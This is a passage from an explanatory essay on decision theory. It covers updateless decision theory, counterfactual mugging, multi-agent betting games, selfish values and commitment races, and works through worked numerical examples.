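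The dispute was still going on in 2026. *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* uses the same defence for people whose probabilities are ranges instead of exact numbers, and who can also lose money over a sequence of bets. DiGiovanni argues that they should bind their future selves if they can. Otherwise, telling them to adopt other beliefs doesn't help, because that too would force a future self to go against what it finds reasonable. The obvious objection is that the commitment then determines how they bet and their beliefs play no part. DiGiovanni returned to this objection in a note of July 2026, and answered in the discussion that beliefs can have no effect on one sequence of bets and still be the right ones to hold in general.

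### Ten red jackets

DiGiovanni also argues that refusing to update doesn't guarantee good plans. The proof that EDT with the narrowest reference class matches the ex ante plan assumes that people in the same epistemic situation always act alike, but he doubts that they must.

Ten people sit in separate cubicles. Someone picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only the chosen person gets a red jacket; if it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket may accept a deal that pays them 1 + *C* dollars on heads and costs them $1 on tails. They all reason the same way, and nobody with a jacket knows anything that distinguishes them from the others.

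If everyone accepts, the group gains 1 + *C* on heads and loses $10 on tails, so the deal is worth taking only if *C* is more than 9. But Ann, who has a red jacket and doesn't update, still gives heads a 50% chance. If she thinks the others' choices are unrelated to hers, she compares a gain of 1 + *C* with a loss of $1 and accepts for any positive *C*. She also accepts if she doesn't care about the others' money.

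Partial links give intermediate answers. Suppose that Ann cares about everyone equally, and that her accepting raises the chance that each other person with a jacket accepts by some fixed amount. The table includes an Ann who updates, for whom heads has a probability of 1/11:

| Increase in each other person's chance of accepting | Smallest acceptable *C* without updating | Smallest acceptable *C* with updating |
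|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 |
| 50 percentage points | 4.5 | 54 |
| 100 percentage points | 9 | 99 |

The right answer is 9 in every row. Updating is correct when the choices are independent, and not updating is correct when they are perfectly linked. When the choices are partly linked, an Ann who updates turns down some good deals, and an Ann who doesn't update accepts some bad ones. For example, with *C* at 6 and the link in the middle row, an Ann who doesn't update values accepting at +75 cents, but the group loses $1.50 on average if everyone accepts.

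It is unclear whether people can think exactly the same thoughts and still decide differently. DiGiovanni suggests that unconscious factors might differ, but says only that he finds such cases plausible. The difficulty also shrinks in a very large universe. A copy of Dora who keeps the prior and thinks her choice has no connection to anyone else's would ignore her calculator and refuse to risk even $2 to win $1. But if there are enough copies, even a faint link between their choices brings the most she would risk back up to nearly $99.

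UDT gives the right answer in the jacket case at any strength of link, because it keeps the coin at 50% and also counts Ann's chance of getting a jacket. Before the toss, she has a 1/20 chance of collecting 1 + *C* dollars, since the coin must land heads and she must be the person chosen, and a 1/2 chance of paying $1. A policy of accepting is therefore worth (1 + *C*)/20 − 1/2 through her own bet, which is positive only when *C* is more than 9. Each linked person adds a fraction of the same amount, which can't change its sign. When Ann merely refused to update, she left out the 9/10 chance that she would have no jacket if the coin landed heads.

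## Choosing for situations that one's own evidence rules out

Ann was wearing a jacket, but to value the jacket deal correctly, she had to count the chance that she would get none. Benja Fallenstein's article *SUDT* contains a version of the deciders' game in which nearly all the weight falls on possibilities that a decider's own evidence rules out.

A million people, including Ann, go into separate rooms. An organiser tosses a biased coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. On heads, the organiser asks all million people to say "heads" or "tails". On tails, the organiser asks only one person, chosen at random. The group gets a good outcome if everyone who answers names the side that came up, and a bad outcome otherwise. Their chance of the good outcome is 99.9% if they all plan to say "tails" and 0.1% if they all plan to say "heads".

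The organiser asks Ann. The chance that the coin landed heads and she heard the question was 0.001. The chance that it landed tails and the organiser picked her was 0.999 × 0.000001, or about one in a million, so heads is now about a thousand times as likely as tails. If everyone's answers are linked, saying "heads" seems to give the group a 99.9% chance of the good outcome, but a group that reasons this way succeeds in only one game out of a thousand.

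There is one heads world and a million tails worlds, one for each person the organiser might pick. When Ann hears the question, she can rule out all but one of the tails worlds. The 999,999 worlds she rules out had 99.9% of the prior probability and provided almost all the reason to say "tails". If Ann keeps to the plan, she should expect the bad outcome, because the plan does well in games where she hears nothing.

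### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

Ann still has a tiny chance of being the one person picked on tails. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) removes even that.

A predictor who is always honest and right tells Ann that a fair coin has landed heads, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would pay on heads. (Nesov has the two sides the other way round.) Ann had never heard of this game, so she has not promised to pay, and she will never play it again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly every branch of the universe, so almost no version of Ann in another branch gets the $10,000.

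Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Once Ann knows that the coin landed heads, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. Under CDT and EDT, she should refuse if she conditions on heads first, but under UDT she should pay. Dividing responsibility can't help here because her probability for tails is now zero, and it stays zero whatever she multiplies it by.

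Fallenstein treats the two problems as the same kind, calls the million-person game the "probably counterfactual mugging", and gives the mugging the same biased coin so that the two match. On heads, the predictor asks Ann to choose, and "heads" brings the good outcome. On tails, the predictor asks nobody and brings about the good outcome only if Ann would have said "tails". The two policies again succeed 0.1% and 99.9% of the time. In the worlds Ann has ruled out, somebody else gives the linked answer in the group game, while the predictor works out Ann's answer in the mugging.

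Fallenstein also gives a reason to care about those worlds. Even if nobody asks Ann, her reasoning exists as a computation, and its result affects what the predictor does. So she can ask what she would want if she were only that computation and the coin had really landed tails. This requires her to doubt that she is having experiences at all, which most people consider the thing they are least likely to be wrong about.

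*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a less exotic card game that is equivalent to the mugging. Ann is equally likely to get a high or a low card, and may show it to Bob. He then states a probability *p* that it is high, and Ann pays *p*² dollars. If she has a low card, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob's probability at 1/2 and costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will then pay a dollar. She pays 50 cents on average if she always shows low cards and 25 cents if she never shows any. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low cards too, which means paying 25 cents for the sake of a situation that she can see hasn't arisen.

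### From many deciders to one prediction

A July 2026 LessWrong post derives the mugging as a limiting case of the group game. It uses smaller stakes, with a deal that loses $1 on heads and wins $5 on tails.

In the first step, the predictor makes the forecast by simulating an Ann who believes the coin has landed heads. In the second, Ann gets the choice 90% of the time on heads and 10% of the time on tails, and the predictor applies her answer in every case. The third step replaces these chances with ten copies of Ann who share a bank account. Nine of them get a green marble on heads and one does on tails, and those with green marbles decide about a single payment. This is Psy-Kosh's game with the signs reversed. The mugging is supposed to be the limiting case as the 90% rises to 100%.

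One can test this by varying the number of copies, *N*. On heads, *N* − 1 copies get a green marble, and on tails only one does. A policy of accepting is worth 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = $2 for any *N*. A copy who sees green assigns heads a probability of (*N* − 1)/*N*. If she follows EDT and treats the answers as linked, accepting is worth (6 − *N*)/*N* dollars to her.

| Copies | Probability of heads after seeing green | Value of accepting, after updating | Ex ante value of accepting |
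|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | +$2.00 | +$2 |
| 6 | 83% | $0 | +$2 |
| 10 | 90% | −$0.40 | +$2 |
| 100 | 99% | −$0.94 | +$2 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | −$0.999994 | +$2 |
| The mugging | 100% | −$1.00 | +$2 |

Both values approach those of the mugging without a jump. The conflict begins at seven copies, long before the evidence rules anything out. Someone who accepts UDT's answer for a million copies therefore can't object to the mugging merely because a small probability has become zero.

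In every row but the last, though, somebody sees a green marble on tails and makes a decision that wins the $5. In the last row, nobody sees a green marble on tails, so the predictor has to supply the answer. Without the predictor, there would be no answer to act on, and a policy of accepting would lose 50 cents on average. The predictor's role entered the argument when Ann's answer was applied in every case. Someone who thinks a forecast is different from a decision can therefore accept every row but the last.

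CDT's answer also changes in the limit. In Fallenstein's group, a causal decision theorist who trusts the others to say "tails" will say it too, however large the group is. Their answers have already spoiled the heads case, so hers can matter only if she is alone. In the mugging, there are no others and her own answer decides the heads case, so she says "heads".

The simulation in the first step also changes the problem, because an Ann who might be a simulation hasn't ruled out tails. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the real Ann on heads or the simulated one on tails, accepting is worth 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = $2 even after she updates, provided that a simulated Ann cares about the real one's money. Cooper and colleagues used the same device to get an agent following CDT to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But Nesov's Ann knows how the coin landed, so this reasoning doesn't apply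 to her.

How Ann counts simulations also matters. In another variation, the predictor asks for $101 on heads and pays only $100 on tails, so a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. On tails, the predictor runs two simulations. Ann then gives a probability of 2/3 to being simulated, and paying seems to be worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33. This is double counting again, because she credits each simulation with the whole $100. If the predictor acts on one of the two at random, each simulation's choice determines only $50 on average, and paying is worth −33 cents.

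### A formal model of updateless choice

Fallenstein's model puts the recipe that UDT used in the coin game into symbols. Each possible world *w* has a prior probability P(*w*), and a policy *π* covers every situation in which somebody may have to choose. The outcome *o*(*w*, *π*) is whatever happens in world *w* if everyone follows *π*, and *u* is the value of that outcome. UDT picks the policy with the highest

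Σ*w* P(*w*) *u*(*o*(*w*, *π*)).

The mugging has two worlds, one situation (the predictor asks Ann for $100) and two policies. Under the policy of paying, Ann loses $100 in the heads world and gains $10,000 in the tails world, so the expected value is $4,950.

The group game has 1,000,001 worlds and a million situations, one for each person. There are 2 to the power of a million policies, but the chance of the good outcome depends only on *n*, the number of people who would say "tails". If *n* is zero, the chance is 0.001. Otherwise the group fails on heads, and the chance is 0.999 × *n*/1,000,000, which is highest when everyone says "tails". If everyone started with "heads", at least 1,002 people would have to switch to "tails" to improve the group's chance.

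The formula doesn't include who actually faces a choice in which world. In the tails world of the mugging, the outcome depends on what the policy prescribes for a situation that never occurs there. The model must therefore treat the mugging the same way as the group game. Fallenstein acknowledges that once the problem is set up this way, it is hard to see why anybody would disagree. The model therefore states UDT's answer precisely but provides little argument for it.

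The model can include a coin toss that takes place only if Ann chooses a certain action, as long as each world specifies how every possible toss would land. So the tosses don't all have to happen before anybody acts, though one reader pointed out that the model seems to require this.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives a general argument for choosing policies. Someone who selects policies can always select the policy of doing whatever conditioning would recommend, but someone who conditions can't always follow the best policy. So choosing policies never does worse than conditioning and sometimes does better, but only if success is measured by ex ante value. Defenders of updating dispute that measure.

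*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that selecting a policy won't have the desired effect if the agent still conditions on the observation. If Ann first rules out tails and then compares "always pay on heads" with "never pay on heads", she is comparing losing $100 with losing nothing.

### What an updateless evidential agent conditions on

EDT normally evaluates an action by supposing both the observation and the action. An updateless version has to suppose "I pay if the predictor asks" without supposing that the predictor has asked. Scott Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that this conditional isn't an ordinary event one can condition on, and compared several ways to interpret it.

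Suppose Ann starts with four equally likely cases. Two of the methods change her probabilities as follows when she supposes that she pays if asked:

| Case | Prior | Rule out refusal on heads | Turn refusal on heads into payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and Ann pays | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Heads, and Ann refuses | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, and the predictor expects payment | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tails, and the predictor expects refusal | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

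The first method lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3, as though Ann's intention to pay could affect the toss. If she had thought there was only a 1% chance that she would pay, resolving to pay would lower the probability of heads from 50% to about 1%. Garrabrant prefers the second method because it keeps that probability at 1/2.

But under the second method, Ann still refuses to pay in the mugging, just as she would if she updated on her observation. The method changes only what happens on heads, so the predictor is as likely as before to expect payment on tails. Paying has an expected value of 1/2 × (−100) + 1/4 × 10,000 = $2,450, and refusing has an expected value of $2,500.

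Garrabrant suggested repairing this by treating the predictor's model of Ann as another instance of her that also sees heads, and making the supposition about both instances together. The predictor is then certain to expect payment, and the value of paying rises to $4,950. Garrabrant found this unsatisfying because Ann has to know in advance where all the instances of her reasoning are. Fallenstein's model needs the same information, since somebody has to write the predictor's behaviour into the outcome function.

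### The other test sheet

A case Nesov published in 2011 combines the mugging with an unreliable calculator like the one in Christiano's bet. Dora is taking a test that asks whether Q, a whole number given by a complicated formula, is even. She considers the two answers equally likely. Her calculator, again right 99% of the time, displays "even", and she writes "even" on her sheet.

The predictor now appears and asks her to consider what would have happened if the calculator had displayed "odd" for the same formula. In that case, the predictor would have written the final answer on her sheet, following the instruction she gives now. What should she tell the predictor to write?

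The updated answer is "even". Whether Q is even doesn't depend on what a calculator displays, and Dora is 99% sure that it is. If the calculator had displayed "odd", that would probably have been one of the rare errors, and she can correct it.

The updateless answer is "odd". Of 100 equally likely runs of the calculator, 99 are right and one is wrong. If Dora says "even", she corrects one sheet if Q is even but spoils 99 if Q is odd. Even and odd each have a prior probability of 1/2, so sheets are right 50% of the time if she says "even" and 99% of the time if she says "odd".

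Dora might combine the two approaches by keeping her 99% and also counting the sheets. Answering "even" then has a 99% chance of correcting one sheet and a 1% chance of spoiling 99. The two answers tie because the two factors of 99, which multiplied in Christiano's bet, cancel here.

Readers argued at length about this, partly because Nesov's story leaves open when the predictor would appear. One of them assumed that the predictor visits one run at random and has Dora's display copied onto the sheets in runs where the other answer appeared. The rule for appearing changes the result:

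| When the predictor appears | Sheets right if the others copy Dora's display | Sheets right if each follows its own display |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the display is "even" | 50% | 99% |
| In a run picked at random | 99% | 99% |
| Only in a run where the calculator is right | 100% | 99% |

In the first row, the predictor appears to a Dora who sees "even", whether Q is even or odd, so the visit isn't evidence for either answer. Copying her display means writing "even" everywhere. In the second row, she is more likely to see the correct answer, and copying her display makes every sheet right 99% of the time and every sheet wrong the other 1%. Because of that 1%, a reader who disliked risk preferred to leave the other sheets alone. In the third row, the visit guarantees that her display is right.

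Nesov's analysis is the first row, because the problem specifies that Dora sees "even" and the predictor asks about "odd". The other reader thought Nesov had wrongly fixed an observation without updating on it. Nesov replied that any thought experiment has to limit the cases it considers. Both calculated correctly for the rule they had in mind, so an updateless chooser who doesn't know the rule also needs a prior over the possible rules.

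If Dora had proved that Q is even, it would seem perverse for her to tell the predictor to write "odd". Nesov called what she learns from a proof logical knowledge and what she learns from a display observational knowledge, and asked why only logical knowledge should carry over to the imagined situation. These calculations don't answer that question. An updateless analysis treats the display as a guide to how to bet, but Nesov accepted that this doesn't explain why Dora feels that she now *knows* the answer.

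### Whether to serve a world that does not exist

Most people's first objection to paying in the mugging is that the $10,000 isn't real. One reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* answered by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. The predictor would then tell Ann that she missed out on $10,000 because she would have refused to pay on heads. She would certainly wish she were the kind of person who pays, the reader argued, and if she wants to be that kind of person, she has to pay when asked. Another reader replied that this describes a situation in which both results are still possible, whereas the coin has already landed and paying can no longer improve Ann's chances of anything.

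That reply is hard to refute on its own terms. Under DiGiovanni's defence of updating, Ann can wish she had made a commitment and still refuse because she didn't make one.

Refusing isn't always inconsistent, either. Under *sophisticated choice*, a standard theory in philosophy, people should predict what they will later do and plan around it. If Ann follows this theory and hears about the game in advance, she foresees that she would refuse, so she never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT in 2009, replied that her theory still fails another test, because if she could change how she makes decisions before the toss, she would choose a way that leads her to pay. Philosophers call a theory *self-recommending* if, by its own standards, one may choose it. Failing this test may or may not make a theory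 irrational, and sophisticated choice may be a good guide for people who can't change how they make decisions.

A different argument is meant to avoid comparing real money with imaginary money. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if Ann would also have paid on the other side. People who pay on both sides always gain $9,900, and people who refuse always get nothing. However, if Ann knows that she will treat both sides alike, her payment is evidence that she would have paid on the other side, so even an updated follower of EDT will pay. If the predictor asks for $200 on one side, the two decisions are no longer exactly symmetrical, and the argument again depends on how closely they are linked.

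Another reader proposed "No-mega", a predictor who rewards the opposite policy by giving $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the original predictor. If the probability of meeting No-mega instead is *p*, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%.

Under UDT, Ann can't change the prior by pointing out that the original predictor is standing in front of her and No-mega is not. No-mega can reward a disposition to refuse even in worlds where the original predictor never appears, so her choice should depend on how likely each predictor was beforehand. The usual presentation of the mugging mentions only one predictor, so this is easy to miss.

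### Selfish values

An agent might also refuse because it cares only about what happens in its own world, an objection one of Fallenstein's readers made in the discussion of *SUDT*. If Ann values good and bad outcomes equally in every world but her own, she should choose "heads" under the model too.

Fallenstein replied that a decision theory should take someone's values as given, so a person who really has those values should choose "heads". But Fallenstein doubted that anyone does, for two reasons. First, Fallenstein would care about the real world even as an unconscious computation that could influence it. Second, ignoring other worlds doesn't always give the same result as updating. If Ann's choice determines whether she exists, she has to assign some value to outcomes in which she doesn't exist, and nothing in ordinary updating corresponds to that value.

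Dai was less confident that UDT solves the mugging. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first values only its own perceptions. The second starts with a fixed description of itself and values whatever happens to the individual who fits that description. The third starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about those who haven't made it. The first and third refuse to pay in the mugging. The second can pay, but people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves.

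Selfishness causes trouble even without a predictor, as it did for Christiano's two copies with buttons. Suppose Ann is selfish and about to be copied. She wants either copy to give up one unit of pleasure if the other will then get two, but a selfish copy will refuse. So she has a reason to change her values before the copying.

Dai doesn't conclude that selfishness is a mistake. An agent that judged its values by those same values might freeze them as they are. A person might instead decide that their values should never have changed in response to observations, and try to restore the original ones. Someone who restored the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. Dai sees no clear way to choose between these options, so UDT's answer to the mugging depends on values that may not be stable.

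### A prior that may be wrong

UDT commits a person to the judgement of an earlier self who knew less. *Embedded Agency* notes that this makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Martín Soto objects that even an earlier self who foresees them all may judge them badly.

For example, Ann and Bob each have to insist or yield. If only one insists, that person gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, each gets 1, and if both insist, each loses 10. Ann's prior is 90% that Bob will yield to someone who has visibly committed to insisting. Committing immediately is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 to her, more than she can get by yielding. But if Bob has the same prior about her, he also commits immediately, and each loses 10.

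Ann could avoid this by waiting to see what Bob does. But Bob would then know that she would yield, so he would have every reason to insist. Even thinking about Bob can lead her to yield if it convinces her that he will insist. So each has a reason to commit before learning much, and the result is a *commitment race*.

Yudkowsky objected to this picture in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He argued that an updateless person doesn't need to avoid information, because learning just means reacting to news as one's past self would have wanted. Soto agreed but said the difficulty returns when the past self decides which actions should depend on which news. Making more of Ann's actions depend on news lets her respond well to Bob, but it also lets him exploit her. No rule settles this for every prior, so people who start with different priors can choose policies that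 clash.

One reader suggested updating on the results of one's own calculations but not on observations of the world. Ann could then think about Bob for as long as she liked. She would lose if a predictor used the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin and she had worked out the digit, but the reader thought such cases rare enough to accept. Soto doubted that everyone would draw the line between calculation and observation in the same place, or that everyone else would give up the advantage of committing early. These problems don't arise in the mugging, because the coin is fair and the predictor is honest, so nobody can reasonably question Ann's prior.

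### Advice for a moment, or a design for an agent

Abram Demski has recently tried to defend UDT without assuming that its prior is right. Demski distinguishes between advising someone and designing a way of deciding. An adviser starts with what Ann believes now and the actions open to her, and so tells her not to pay. A designer tests a complete decision procedure on a problem, and in the mugging would find that procedures that pay gain $4,950 on average.

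Testing a decision procedure requires some rule about which problems are fair, since a procedure can hardly be at fault for acting on false information. Demski therefore asks for *calibration*, meaning that the probabilities given to a procedure match what happens when that procedure is in the problem. Some well-known examples fail this requirement. In one, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, so smokers get cancer more often although smoking is harmless. CDT recommends smoking to everyone, so if everyone followed it, smoking would no longer be evidence of the gene and the statistics in the story would be false.

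Whether the mugging meets the requirement depends on how strict the requirement is. A looser form checks probabilities only against worlds where the observation really occurs, so the predictor may consider what Ann would do if she saw heads even when the coin has landed tails. UDT with the right prior is then the best procedure for any problem that meets the requirement. Under a stricter form, an imagined Ann must know that she might be imaginary. Seeing heads then doesn't rule out tails for her, so updating can also lead her to pay. Demski prefers the looser form because it seems to cover more problems, but allows that the two may be equally general.

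Demski counts UDT's need for a prior as a drawback. CDT and EDT can work from Ann's present beliefs, but UDT also needs the beliefs she had before she saw anything, and it is unclear what those should include for a real person.

Demski's last argument is that a single agent's many decisions serve common purposes, so good advice shouldn't set one of them against another. An Ann who refuses to pay on heads saves $100 but costs the Ann who sees tails $10,000. That is a conflict if both want the same thing, but Demski allows that they may not, because what an agent cares about can include how the coin really landed. An Ann who wants money only in the actual world may then refuse to pay without working against herself.
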